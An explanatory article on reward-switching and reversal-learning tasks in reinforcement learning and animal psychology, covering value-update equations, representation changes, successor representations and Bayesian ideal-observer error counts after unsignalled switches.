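# Reward-switching tasks in reinforcement learning as a test of flexible adaptation

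## What is a reward-switching task?

A reward-switching task tests how a learner adapts when a choice that used to earn a reward stops earning it. The learner, which may be an animal, a person or a computer program, chooses repeatedly among a few options and earns a reward for choosing the right one. After a while the experimenter changes which option is right, usually without any signal, and measures how long the learner takes to switch. Psychologists have run such experiments on animals since at least the 1930s. Machine-learning researchers now run them on artificial agents, including the language models behind chatbots.

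In a simple reward-switching task, the learner sees pictures of a dog, a boat and a chair on every trial and picks one. At first, picking the dog earns a reward of 1 and picking either of the others earns 0. The photographs vary from trial to trial (a spaniel, then a greyhound), so memorising one of them is of little use. The reward depends on the stimulus category, a class of stimuli whose members are all rewarded or all unrewarded at a given time. Each picture is an exemplar of its category. Later, the reward switches from dogs to boats without any signal on the screen, so the learner picks a dog, as it has done successfully for dozens of trials, and gets no reward.

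Blakeman and Mareschal (2020), in *Selective Particle Attention*, built almost exactly this task for an artificial agent. They chose three categories at random from Caltech 101, a collection of photographs in 101 object classes, and ran 200 blocks of 50 trials. A block is a run of trials during which the contingency, the rule for which choice is rewarded, stays the same, and a switch is the point where it changes. For each block they drew one category at random to give a reward of +1, and the agent could learn which one only from its rewards. If the draws were independent, the rewarded category stayed the same at about a third of the block boundaries. Ten further blocks used photographs that the agent had not seen in training, to check that it had learned about the categories rather than just memorised individual photographs.

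### Agents, values and the error-correcting update

Reward-switching tasks are described in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of learners that improve through reward instead of demonstration. Jensen (2023) defines the standard terms in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*. The learner is called an agent. At each step, it is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and it learns by changing the policy to receive more reward. The agent finds out only the reward for the action it took, not what another action would have brought.

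Many agents choose by way of values. The value of a state, V, is the total reward that the agent expects from there on, and a common way to learn it is to nudge the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the nudge. In the picture task each trial ends with its payoff, and the agent's pick has no effect on what comes next. The term for the next state drops out and leaves

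V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is now the payoff that the agent expects from picking a given kind of picture. The difference r − V is the prediction error. When a picture pays more than the agent expected its value rises, and when it pays less its value falls.

Suppose α is 0.2, the value of dogs has reached 1, and boats and chairs are both at 0. The reward then switches from dogs to boats. Each unrewarded choice of a dog multiplies the value of dogs by 0.8, taking it to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51. It never reaches 0, so an agent that always chose the option with the highest value would keep picking dogs forever. The agent needs some exploration, and a crude way to get it is to choose at random on a fixed share of trials, which Blakeman and Mareschal set at one in five. Eventually a random choice lands on a boat, and the value of boats rises from 0 to 0.2. The value of dogs falls below 0.2 after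 eight unrewarded picks. Each of those eight picks is a perseverative error, meaning a choice of the previously rewarded option after a switch has made it wrong.

So far the agent could keep its values in a table with one row per category. Photographs do not arrive with their categories attached, however, and a table with one row per photograph would have no entry for a picture that the agent had never seen. Agents that work from images use a neural network instead, and it helps to think of the network in two stages. The first computes a representation, φ(x), an internal code for the picture x in the form of a list of numbers. The second, the readout, turns that code into a value or a choice. With the simplest possible readout, a weighted sum, the value and its update are

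V(x) = w · φ(x)

w ← w + α(r − V(x))φ(x)

The prediction error is the same as before, but the network now uses it to adjust the weights w, and the weights of the most active features change the most. When a spaniel brings less reward than predicted, the value of greyhounds also falls, to the extent that the two share features.

Blakeman and Mareschal's agent separates the two stages unusually clearly. The representation comes from VGG-16, an image network already trained to classify photographs, whose weights they froze. VGG-16 outputs 512 maps of visual features. An adjustable attention weight scales each map up or down, and a small three-layer network then computes the value of the picture. Because VGG-16 is frozen, any change at a switch must happen in the parts of the agent that come after it. Many other agents train both stages together, which makes the stages harder to separate.

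### The task in symbols

Write k(x) for the category of stimulus x, and c for the context, the hidden variable that fixes which category pays. If the agent chooses stimulus x on trial t, its reward is

r = 1 if k(x) = c, and r = 0 otherwise.

The context c is constant within a block and changes at each switch. The hazard rate is the probability of a switch on any given trial. The agent sees the pictures and its own reward, but it never sees c and is not given k(x) as a label.

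Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. From the agent's point of view, the hidden context c breaks this assumption, because the same spaniel gives a reward of 1 in one block and 0 in the next. Adding c to the state would restore the assumption, but the agent cannot observe c. It can relearn its values after every switch, or it can infer the current context from recent outcomes, which is called context inference. Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025), in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, make the corresponding point about animal experiments on shifting rules. The same experiment can count as continual learning, in which the learner's parameters change, or as in-context learning, in which they stay fixed and the learner infers the rule from what it has just seen.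 They add that there is no clear distinction between the two in animals.

In one common variation, rewards are probabilistic. The *Reversal Learning Task* entry in the HED Task Catalog, a draft catalogue of psychological tasks, gives 80/20 and 70/30 as typical odds. At 80/20, the right choice is usually rewarded on 80 per cent of trials and the wrong one on 20 per cent, so a single unrewarded trial may reflect a switch or just bad luck.

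In the other variation, the context determines the correct responses to a whole set of stimuli. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the stimuli are four made-up words such as "baf" and "teq", and the answer to each is either left or right. A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. Two contexts alternate over blocks of 15 to 32 trials, and each switch reverses the correct answer for all four words. A learner that has grasped this structure could, in principle, use a mistake on one word after a switch to correct its answers to the other three.

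### Four kinds of change

Several procedures go by overlapping names, and the useful way to tell them apart is to ask what the experimenter alters.

In a single reversal, the outcomes of two options are swapped once. Izquierdo, Brigman and colleagues (2017) describe the classic form in *The neural basis of reversal learning*. A subject learns to discriminate between two pictures or two locations, one of which always gives a reward. When its choices reach a set standard, the experimenter swaps the outcomes, and training continues until the subject meets a standard again. Rats and mice often complete only one reversal.

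Serial reversals repeat the swap. In a dataset that *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) uses as its example, nine mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave water. Whenever a mouse had collected 75 per cent of the available rewards over the last 15 choices, the water moved to the other spout. Each session had three reversals, and so four blocks, in roughly 100 choices. Because the swap repeats, the subject can also learn that the payoff moves. The dog, boat and chair task is a serial reversal task with a third option. After a switch from dogs to boats, picking a dog is a different mistake from picking a chair, and a two-option task cannot show the difference.

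A shift to another stimulus dimension is a deeper change than a reversal. Suppose every picture also has a coloured border, which has always been unrelated to the payoff. The experimenter then stops paying for boats and starts paying for red borders, whatever the picture inside. In the notation above, a reversal changes c, while this shift replaces the function k. The best-known case is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The participant sorts cards that differ in the number, colour and shape of their symbols, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the sorting rule has changed, for example from colour to shape. Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues (2015), in *The rat's not for turning*, explain the distinction in terms of attention: every discrimination requires a subject to attend to something, but only a shift between dimensions requires the subject to move that attention elsewhere.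 A widely used computerised battery for people and other primates includes both kinds of change, typically with a reversal after each new discrimination.

The fourth kind keeps the reward rule the same but changes the environment's dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to the agent's actions. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) gives an example in CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. After 500 episodes, the simulator raises gravity from 9.8 to 30 and doubles the pole's mass without telling the agent. The agent still earns the same reward for keeping the pole balanced, but the movements it learned no longer work.

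The difference between changed rewards and changed dynamics matters because an agent can store the two separately. One scheme for doing so is the successor representation, which *Predictive representations* (2024) treats at length. The agent keeps a matrix M of how often, with discounting, it expects to visit each state from each other state, and a separate list r of what each state pays. The values are then

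v = M r

If the payoffs change, the agent can plug in the new r and get usable values immediately, but a change in the dynamics makes M wrong, and the agent has to relearn it from experience. Jensen notes that M also reflects the agent's old policy, so it undervalues a newly rewarding place that the old policy seldom reached. This problem hardly arises in the picture task, because every trial ends after one choice and all three categories are always available.

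A task's name is a poor guide to the kind of change it involves. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tests agents on action reversal, reward relocation, observation reversal and reward-sign change, reasoning that the form of a change determines what earlier learning remains useful. Action reversal, where left and right swap their effects, changes the dynamics and leaves the goal where it was, although its name suggests a task similar to the mouse experiment.

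### From animal discrimination to reinforcement learning

The task began as an addition to discrimination learning, in which an animal learns that one of two stimuli leads to food. Switching which stimulus led to food afterwards took little extra work. In a standard arrangement for monkeys, the experimenter lowers an opaque screen, baits one of two food wells and raises the screen, and the monkey pushes aside an object to look underneath. Rodent laboratories use mazes, levers and touchscreens.

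A card-sorting test applied the idea to people. According to Lancaster University's *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test (WCST)*, David A. Grant devised the test at the University of Wisconsin and first published it in 1948, and clinicians came to use it as an indicator of frontal lobe damage. A year later, Harry Harlow published experiments that gave monkeys one new pair of objects after another, so the task was to learn how to learn a new pair.

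Switching rewards for whole categories of stimuli began with experiments on pigeons. Hosokawa, Honda and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories*, describe Vaughan's procedure, in which pecking at 20 of 40 stimuli brought reward and pecking at the other 20 did not. The experimenter then repeatedly reversed the outcomes for all 40 at once. The stimuli in each group had nothing in common except their outcome. Hosokawa and colleagues call such a group a functional category, as opposed to a perceptual category, whose members look alike. Dogs, boats and chairs are perceptual categories, but they are also functional ones under a payoff rule that gives every member of a category the same outcome.

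Reinforcement-learning researchers have adopted these designs. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) tested a deep network on a version of Harlow's task. *Representation Learning for Context-Dependent Decision-Making* (2022) turned card sorting into a reinforcement-learning problem with a new rule every 20 rounds. More recent testbeds place the reward switch in a larger environment. In one experiment in *Forager* (2026), an agent moves around collecting coloured objects, and the reward for each colour changes every 250,000 steps on a hidden schedule. By comparison, Blakeman and Mareschal's agent had 50 trials per block.

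### Why researchers use it

At a switch, the pictures stay the same but their values change. An agent that could tell a dog from a boat still can, so it only needs to re-evaluate them, which means learning their new values. In an ordinary learning problem, slow progress may come from poor perception or from slow valuation, and the score alone doesn't show which. A switch helps separate the two because it changes the values without changing what the agent has to perceive. *A Useful Motif for Flexible Task Learning* (2017) includes a comparison that uses this. After an agent had learned to respond to two classes of image, the researchers either reversed the classes or introduced two new ones. Only the new classes could require the agent to learn new visual distinctions.

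The procedure has also been used to measure flexibility in many species. *Behavioral flexibility* (Lea, Chow and colleagues, 2020) cites its use in pike, guppies, skinks, doves, grackles, coyotes and great apes. It is less clear what the procedure measures. Psychologists long took reversal to measure the ability to inhibit a habitual response. Izquierdo and colleagues propose that a subject may also need to learn from rewards and their absence, estimate how likely a reversal is, and form some idea of how the task is structured.

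Whether an agent can adapt without changing its perception depends on what it learned before the switch. While dogs are rewarded, an agent that trains its own representation has a reason to distinguish dogs from everything else, but not boats from chairs. If its representation does not separate boats from chairs, then once the reward moves to boats, the agent has to learn to tell the two apart, as well as learning that boats are now rewarded.

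## What has to change inside an agent when the rewarded category changes?

Suppose the representation in the picture task is ideal, with every dog coded as (1, 0, 0), every boat as (0, 1, 0) and every chair as (0, 0, 1). The value of a picture is w · φ(x), so while dogs are rewarded, the right weights are w = (1, 0, 0). When the reward moves to boats, the right weights become (0, 1, 0). Two weights have to change, and φ can stay the same. At the same learning rate as before, 0.2, ten rewarded picks of boats raise the second weight to 0.89. Every boat then has that value, including boats the agent has not seen since the switch.

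A short formula gives the spread from one picture to another. When the agent picks x and gets a prediction error of δ, the value of any other picture x′ changes by

αδ K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

K measures how much the codes of the two photographs overlap. Here it is 1 for two boats and 0 for a boat and a chair. If an agent has a separate table row for each photograph, K is 0 for any two different photographs, so the agent has to learn the value of each boat separately.

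### When the representation has merged two categories

An agent that trains its own representation may have merged boats and chairs while dogs were the rewarded category, using the code (1, 0) for dogs and (0, 1) for everything else. These codes predict every reward in that block perfectly. After the reward switches to boats, no readout weights w can give boats and chairs different values, because the value of both is the second weight. The agent can learn to stop choosing dogs, but it can't learn to choose boats over chairs. Rewarded boats push the second weight towards 1 and unrewarded chairs push it towards 0, so it stays near 0.5. The agent gets about half of the available reward however long it trains the readout. An experimenter could see this in the agent's errors, which would shift from choosing dogs to choosing chairs and stay there.

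To do better, the agent has to change φ. A network that trains both stages also uses the prediction error to adjust θ, the weights that compute the representation:

θ ← θ + α(r − V(x)) ∂V(x)/∂θ

With the shared value at 0.5, a boat produces an error of +0.5 and a chair an error of −0.5, so the two kinds of picture push θ in opposite directions. If the early layers still respond differently to hulls and chair legs, these opposing updates gradually separate the codes. The agent is then relearning perception, which requires much more learning than changing two numbers.

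How much a real network merges categories it doesn't currently need to tell apart depends on how it learns. *Do Mice Grok?* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2024) draws on a distinction between a lazy regime, in which a network's features stay close to their random starting point, and a rich regime, in which they change to suit the current task. A lazy network would probably keep boats and chairs apart, though perhaps in a form that a simple readout cannot use well. A rich network would have sharper features for dogs but could lose the distinction between boats and chairs.

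A task with only two categories cannot expose this kind of loss. If the agent sees only dogs and boats, it needs the same distinction before and after the switch, with the sign reversed.

### Reversal and non-reversal shifts

The psychologists Howard and Tracy Kendler studied a version of this question in the 1950s and 1960s by comparing two kinds of switch. For example, there might be four objects (large black, large white, small black and small white), with a reward at first for choosing a large one. In a reversal shift, the reward moves to the small ones. In a non-reversal shift, it moves to the black ones, whatever their size.

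A reversal changes the outcome of all four objects, while a non-reversal shift changes only two, because the large black object is still rewarded and the small white one still isn't. A subject that has learned about each object separately has half as much to relearn after a non-reversal shift, so it should find that shift easier. A subject that has learned to choose by size should find the reversal easier, because size still determines the outcome. The Kendlers found that rats and nursery-school children tended to learn the non-reversal shift faster, while older children and college students learned the reversal faster. They concluded that older subjects respond through an intermediate step, such as silently naming the size, instead of linking each object directly to a choice.

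The readout model complicates that conclusion. Let s be +1 for large and −1 for small, and let u be +1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the representation is φ = (as, bu), where a and b are the strengths of the two features, and code the rewards as +1 and −1. After a reversal, the agent's error depends only on size and shrinks at a rate proportional to a². After a non-reversal shift, the agent has to unlearn size at that same rate and also learn brightness at a rate proportional to b². If a and b are equal, the non-reversal shift is easier because the total error starts out half as large, even though the agent represents size well and has not learned the objects one by one. Reversal is easier only when a is well above b. Faster reversal is therefore evidence that the representation has come to favour the previously rewarded dimension, but a faster non-reversal shift is weak evidence for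 object-by-object learning.

### Training past mastery

If practice strengthens the relevant feature, it should also make a reversal easier. Psychologists have reported this since the 1950s as the overtraining reversal effect. Animals that keep practising a discrimination after mastering it learn its reversal in fewer trials than animals that stop at mastery. The effect is puzzling if practice simply strengthens a habit, because a stronger habit should take longer to undo. In an early explanation, Elijah Lovejoy proposed in 1966 that extra practice fixes the animal's attention on the relevant dimension. Experiments with cats and rhesus monkeys led to a dispute over how general the effect is.

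Kumar and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of feature learning. Let y be the list of correct answers, coded +1 and −1, and let K now stand for the whole table of overlaps between stimuli. If an agent keeps its features fixed and trains only the readout on the reversed answers, −y, its squared error after training time t is

L(t) = yᵀ exp(−2Kt) y

In the simplest case, y is an eigenvector of K, meaning that multiplying y by K only scales it by a factor λ. The error then falls as exp(−2λt). λ is large when stimuli with the same answer have similar codes and stimuli with opposite answers have opposite codes. Flipping every answer leaves λ unchanged, so features that suit a task suit its reversal equally well. In the merged representation, with equal numbers of boats and chairs, the list that is +1 for boats, −1 for chairs and 0 for dogs has a λ of zero, so the part of the error along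 that list never shrinks.

One test of the idea used a small simulated network trained to tell one target odour from 200 others. The labels were then flipped and only the readout was retrained. The trained network reached a low test error on the reversed task faster than a network with random features, which could not reach a low error through its readout alone.

This shows that an agent can reuse learned features in a reversal. It does not directly show the overtraining effect, which is a difference between animals that have just mastered a task and those that have practised for longer. Kumar and colleagues treat the gap between a random and a trained network as an analogy for that difference. Their evidence that features keep improving after mastery comes from mice, whose brain responses to target and non-target odours grew more distinct over weeks of further practice. That experiment did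 not include a reversal. The formula also starts the readout at zero. An agent that starts from its old answers has twice the error, and so four times the squared error, and the error is larger still if longer practice makes those answers more extreme. The benefit of better features has to outweigh this larger starting error, which might be one reason why not every study has found the effect.

Hosokawa and colleagues varied the amount of extra practice on a much smaller scale, in two monkeys. Each session introduced eight new pictures, some predicting juice and the others salt water, and each block showed every picture once. When the reversal came right after the first perfect block, the two monkeys needed an average of 3.8 and 4.3 blocks to respond perfectly again. After four extra blocks (32 trials), both averaged 2.0. One perfect block is a lenient standard of mastery, though, so part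 of the benefit may have come from finishing the original learning.

### Where in the network the change happens

The readouts described so far have a single set of weights, but a readout can have several layers, and it then matters which ones the agent retrains. The agent in *A Useful Motif for Flexible Task Learning* saw one picture at a time, of a Boston terrier or a monarch butterfly, and earned a reward for touching the correct half of a simulated screen. A frozen VGG-16 supplied 4,096 visual features, and a trainable module predicted the reward for touching each point. In the design that the researchers favoured, the module reduced the features to eight numbers before combining them with the touch position.

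*A Useful Motif for Flexible Task Learning* tested a trained module by either reversing the two sides or replacing the pictures with race cars and pandas, with every layer frozen except the squeezing layer. The paper reports that the module adapted immediately in both conditions and learned faster than a module starting from scratch. A larger conventional module, which mixed touch position with the visual features from the start, benefited little from its earlier training, and freezing its second layer slowed it further.

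An idealised version of the successful module shows why so little has to change. Let z be a weighted sum of the visual features that is positive for terriers and negative for butterflies, and let h be the horizontal position of the touch, negative on the left. If terriers go on the left, the predicted reward is

R(−h) R(z) + R(h) R(−z)

where R(n) is n when n is positive and 0 otherwise. Reversing the sign of the weights that produce z swaps the two sides. The later layers, which match a category to a side, carry over intact. The whole module is a readout of VGG-16's features, and within it the useful place to make the change was the first layer.

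The new classes differed less from the reversed ones than it appears, because all four kinds of picture came from ImageNet, the labelled photographs on which VGG-16 was trained. VGG-16's features could therefore already distinguish race cars from pandas. For the new classes, the module only had to learn a new boundary between existing features, so the comparison gives little evidence about an agent whose representation has merged the categories it now needs to tell apart.

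### Tasks with many steps

In a maze, the reward may come several moves after the choice that led to it, so the value of a place depends both on what the agent will meet from there and on what those things pay. Successor features keep the two apart. If the reward in each state is w · φ(s), then

ψ(s) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]

V(s) = w · ψ(s)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow s, and E is the average over what might happen under the agent's current policy. So ψ(s) is a forecast of the features that the agent will meet, with later ones counting for less. The successor representation is the special case in which every state is its own feature, which becomes impractical when there are very many states. When each trial is a single choice of picture, ψ reduces to φ.

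Suppose an agent can choose between two doors. The left door opens onto a corridor with a dog and then a boat, and the right door onto a corridor with a boat and then a chair. With γ at 0.9, the forecasts for dog, boat and chair are (1, 0.9, 0) for the left door and (0, 1, 0.9) for the right. While dogs are rewarded, the left door is worth 1 and the right door 0. Once the agent has learned that boats are rewarded instead, the left door is worth 0.9 and the right door 1, and the agent can change doors without exploring either corridor again.

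Now leave the payoffs alone and swap the corridors. The agent still has the right w, but both forecasts are wrong, and it will keep choosing the worse door until it has relearned them. *Predictive representations* gives the successor representation in a form that makes the reason plain:

M = T(I − γT)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and T holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy. The payoffs do not appear in the formula, but any change to T changes M.

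Which part of the agent uses the forecast also matters. In *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, Tsurumi and Morita (2025) simulated agents with a critic, which estimates values, and an actor, which uses the critic's prediction errors to learn which move to make. Each component could use either the successor representation or a plain code with a separate entry for every location. The agents learned to reach a reward in one corner of a small maze and avoid a punishment in another. After 20 rewards, the researchers swapped the reward and the punishment.

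Agents took more steps to find the reward after the swap. The increase was smallest when the critic used the successor representation and the actor used the plain code. Giving the successor representation to the actor made the increase larger. The worst arrangement, a plain critic with a successor-representation actor, did even worse than its average suggests, because the averages leave out runs that reached a step limit before collecting 20 more rewards. That happened in 148 of its 500 runs, compared with no more than 5 in any other arrangement.

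In mazes where the reward stayed put, the successor representation sped up learning more in the actor than in the critic. Tsurumi and Morita point out that when an actor uses it, learning a move in one place also changes preferences elsewhere. This helps when the agent first learns the maze, but after the swap it would also spread preferences for moves towards what is now the punishment. The successor representation suits the critic better, because values are sums of payoffs weighted by predicted future visits, whereas action preferences are not. The agents in this experiment learned the representation by moving at random before there was any reward and then kept it fixed, so it was not biased towards the old route.

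### The unseen-exemplar test

An experimenter usually cannot inspect φ or w in an animal, but a behavioural test can still distinguish an agent that re-evaluates a category from one that relearns its members one at a time. The experimenter records the agent's choice the first time each exemplar appears after a switch, which in effect measures the overlap K from behaviour. Suppose that since the reward moved from dogs to boats, the agent has picked two dogs without reward and one ferry with reward. It now sees a greyhound, a canoe and a stool for the first time since the switch. If it learns about photographs individually, the greyhound still has its old high value and the canoe still has no value. If it has re-evaluated the categories, the canoe has already gained value and the greyhound has lost some.

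The experimenter has to keep the agent from learning the answer during the test. Urcuioli, in *Categorization & Acquired Equivalence*, describes two precautions from related experiments on pigeons. One is to reward the birds whichever choice they make on test trials. The other is to test two groups, one rewarded for choices consistent with the expected transfer and one rewarded for the opposite choices. If the birds were only learning quickly during the test, both groups would do equally well.

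With dogs and boats as the categories, a positive result would show that learning about some members of a category spreads to others, but not that the grouping was learned during the task. A canoe looks more like a ferry than like a dog, so the representations of the two boats may have overlapped before the task began. To show that an animal has learned a grouping, an experimenter needs sets whose members are no more similar to each other than to members of the other set.

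Vaughan's 1988 experiment on pigeons met that condition. *A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons*, by Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues, describes how Vaughan arbitrarily divided 40 slides, all of trees, into two sets. He repeatedly reversed the sets' outcomes, keeping each arrangement for a number of sessions before the next reversal. *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)* (Goodman, 2011) reproduces individual birds' accuracy over the first 40 trials after each reversal. Accuracy was low at first and rose gradually over successive reversals. Eventually, a bird changed its response to the rest of a set after seeing only a few slides with changed outcomes.

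The slides were divided arbitrarily, so resemblance cannot explain the fast switching. A shared history of reward could produce it through two mechanisms. The birds may have learned a new feature that was positive for one set and negative for the other, so a reversal would require changing the sign of one weight. Or they may have memorized which 40 slides were rewarded in each of two contexts and used the first few outcomes to infer which context applied. The experiment does not distinguish between these mechanisms.

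Critics suggested instead that, after so much practice with the same 40 slides, the birds had learned to reverse each slide individually. Hosokawa and colleagues reasoned that such a skill should fail with new pictures. After more than 200 training sessions on familiar sets, their monkeys always got the first trial after a reversal wrong, since nothing signalled the change. In about nine sessions out of ten, they then responded correctly to all seven remaining pictures. When the researchers introduced eight new pictures and reversed them for the first time, the monkeys recovered just as fast. With sets of up to 20 pictures, initial learning took longer, but performance in the first block after the reversal did not decline significantly. For one monkey, that last comparison rests on only 14 sessions, too few to rule out a modest effect.

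The new pictures answer the critics but leave another explanation open. A monkey could remember each picture separately and follow a general rule of doing the opposite of what it remembers after an unexpected outcome. With two outcomes, this rule gives the same choices as a category would. With three categories, such as dogs, boats and chairs, the rule would fail because "not dogs" does not specify which of the other two is now rewarded.

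Other species have passed versions of the test in which the experimenter withholds some stimuli after a reversal and brings them back later:

- Pergher, Huziwara and Tomanari (2025), in *Eye movements along the establishment of functional stimuli classes*, describe an experiment on six preschool children who learned three pairs of stimuli. After a reversal they practised only two of the pairs. When the third pair returned, all six children responded according to the new rule before they had received any feedback on it.
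- Behaviorist Book Club's *Functional equivalence classes in rats* reproduces the abstract of a 2023 study by Galizio and colleagues, who used two sets of six odours. The transfer to withheld odours was weak and variable in their first experiment, and strong in a second one with a changed procedure.
- Jitsumori and colleagues asked whether pigeons would link patterns that had never reversed together in training but had each reversed with a common partner. They gave no reward on test trials and ran each test under both contingencies, so that a bird repeating what had last worked for a pattern would average 50 per cent. Two of the four pigeons showed one of the two untrained links.

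Pigeons can also fail to extend a change to the rest of a category. In a 1989 experiment, whose abstract appears at Behaviorist Book Club, pigeons learned to classify 48 stimuli and then learned new responses to four of them. When the other 44 returned, the birds' choices matched their original training better than the new training. These birds had not been through a long series of reversals, and Vaughan's birds were also slow before they had that experience. A learner has little reason to expect the members of a category to change together if it has never seen them do so.

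Passing the test does not require fast switching either. Goodman trained four pigeons to report whether two pictures were the same or different, and repeatedly swapped the responses for "same" and "different". In the first session after a reversal, the birds were right on only 28 per cent of "same" trials and 33 per cent of "different" trials, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and this did not improve over eight reversals. Yet when Goodman later tested them with pictures they had never seen, they applied the current rule as accurately as they did to familiar ones.

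## How fast could a perfect agent adapt?

Here, a perfect agent knows the rules of the task and is uncertain only about the current context and when switches occur. Even this agent makes errors after an unsignalled switch, because it has to choose before it can find out that anything has changed. The number of unavoidable errors depends on the number of categories, the reliability of the rewards and the hazard rate.

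### When rewards are certain

In the picture task, the right choice always pays and a wrong one never does. If dogs have been paying and a dog now brings nothing, the reward must have moved to one of the other K − 1 categories. The agent's best plan is to try them one at a time without repeating any. The right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between, so the agent makes between 0 and K − 2 further errors, or (K − 2)/2 on average. Adding the error that revealed the switch gives

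1 + (K − 2)/2 = K/2

That is 1 error for two categories, 1.5 for three and 5 for ten.

If the reward did not switch at about a third of the block boundaries in Blakeman and Mareschal's experiment, a perfect agent would average 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 error per block of 50 trials, or 98 per cent correct. An agent that picks at random on one trial in five makes about 6.7 errors per block from those picks alone (50 × 0.2 × 2/3). A score well below 98 per cent may therefore be due more to exploration than to slow adaptation.

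The count also assumes that the agent cannot predict the switch. If the reward alternated between two categories exactly every 50 trials, an agent that counted trials would make no errors.

### When rewards are uncertain

When the right choice sometimes fails, the agent has to weigh the chance of a switch against the chance of bad luck. The optimal way to do this is a Bayesian filter. The agent keeps a belief b(c), the probability that context c is in force, and revises it in two steps after every trial. The first step applies Bayes' rule to the outcome:

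b′(c) = P(r | choice, c) b(c) / Σ P(r | choice, c*) b(c*)

where the sum runs over every possible context c*. The second step allows for a switch before the next trial, with hazard rate h and every other context equally likely to follow:

b(c) ← (1 − h) b′(c) + h (1 − b′(c)) / (K − 1)

Take two options, A and B, that pay on 80 and 20 per cent of trials and trade places at a switch. Let b be the belief that A is the better one. If the agent picks A, the first step is

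after a win: b′ = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

after a loss: b′ = 0.2b / (0.2b + 0.8(1 − b))

During a long run of wins, b rises until the gain from each win equals the reduction from allowing for a switch. With h = 0.05, this happens when 3b² − 2.75b − 0.05 = 0, so b = 0.934. The first loss lowers b′ to 0.187 / (0.187 + 0.052) = 0.781, and allowing for a switch gives b = 0.95 × 0.781 + 0.05 × 0.219 = 0.753. The second loss lowers b′ to 0.151 / (0.151 + 0.198) = 0.432, which gives b = 0.439. B is now more likely to be the better option, so the agent should leave A after two losses in a row. With h = 0.01, it should leave after three.

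| Hazard rate | Belief in A after many wins | After one loss | After two losses | After three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | (already left) |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

After a switch, A fails on 80 per cent of trials. An agent that waits for two losses in a row therefore makes (1 + 0.8)/0.8² = 2.8 errors on average, and one that waits for three makes 4.8. The filter does slightly better than either, because earlier losses still lower its belief in A a little. It also leaves A by mistake now and then, since any two picks of the better option both fail 4 per cent of the time. Such a mistake does little harm, because at h = 0.05 one unrewarded pick of B raises the belief in A from 0.44 to 0.73, and the agent goes straight back to A.

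How quickly a perfect agent switches depends on the reward odds as well as the hazard rate. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc*, a study of a brain region involved in learning from reward, gives its ideal observer a 5 per cent chance of reversal per trial and reward odds of 70/10. A loss is weaker evidence of a reversal there than at 80/20, because the better option fails 30 per cent of the time rather than 20. After a long run of wins, three losses in a row lower the agent's belief that its current option is the better one from 0.94 to 0.81, 0.58 and then 0.33, so it switches after the third loss, compared with the second at 80/20.

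Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, rewrite the two-option filter in terms of the log odds, L = log[b/(1 − b)]. At 80/20, each outcome adds or subtracts log 4. Between outcomes, the possibility of a switch pulls L towards zero and keeps it from starting the next trial above

log[(1 − h)/h]

This ceiling corresponds to a belief of 1 − h. Because of the ceiling, undoing 500 wins takes no more losses than undoing 20. An agent that assumed h = 0 would have no ceiling and would need 20 losses just to cancel 20 wins.

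To use the filter, a learner needs a value for the hazard rate h. Glaze and colleagues found that people adjust to different hazard rates, though imperfectly. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* describes recurrent networks that learn to handle reversals through practice.

Perfect performance also depends on how much information the agent has about the schedule. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an 80/20 task in which blocks after the first lasted 125 to 175 trials. Their ideal observer used this range to track 350 hidden states, one for each combination of the better side and the number of trials left in the block, so it could attribute losses early in a block to chance. It earned a reward on 77 per cent of trials, close to the 80 per cent expected from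 always choosing the better side. After a switch, it took 2.2 trials to reach 50 per cent accuracy, while the mice took 11.3. The mice earned a reward on 62 per cent of all trials.

A much cruder agent, which repeats a choice after every win and changes after every loss, picks the better option on 80 per cent of trials and so earns a reward on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. It needs to remember only the last trial, but it would still have outperformed the mice.

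### How the simple value update compares

When rewards are certain and there are two options, the minimum is one error after a switch. Suppose an agent uses the simple value update with a learning rate of 0.1 and has learned that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Suppose it also treats each failure of A as a success for B, and so updates both values. After n errors, it values A at 0.9ⁿ and B at 1 − 0.9ⁿ. A is still ahead after six errors, at 0.53 to 0.47, and falls behind after the seventh, at 0.48 to 0.52, so the agent makes seven errors before it changes to B.

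An agent does worse with the usual update, which leaves the value of the unchosen option unchanged. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Woo, Balaji and Soltani, 2025) simulates models of this kind. If B's value is exactly 0, an agent that always picks the option with the higher value never switches. If B's value is 0.05, the agent switches after 29 errors. If the agent has hardly tried B, and B's value is still at its starting point of 0.5, it switches after seven. Unless the agent explores, the more thoroughly it has learned that B is worthless, the longer it keeps choosing A.

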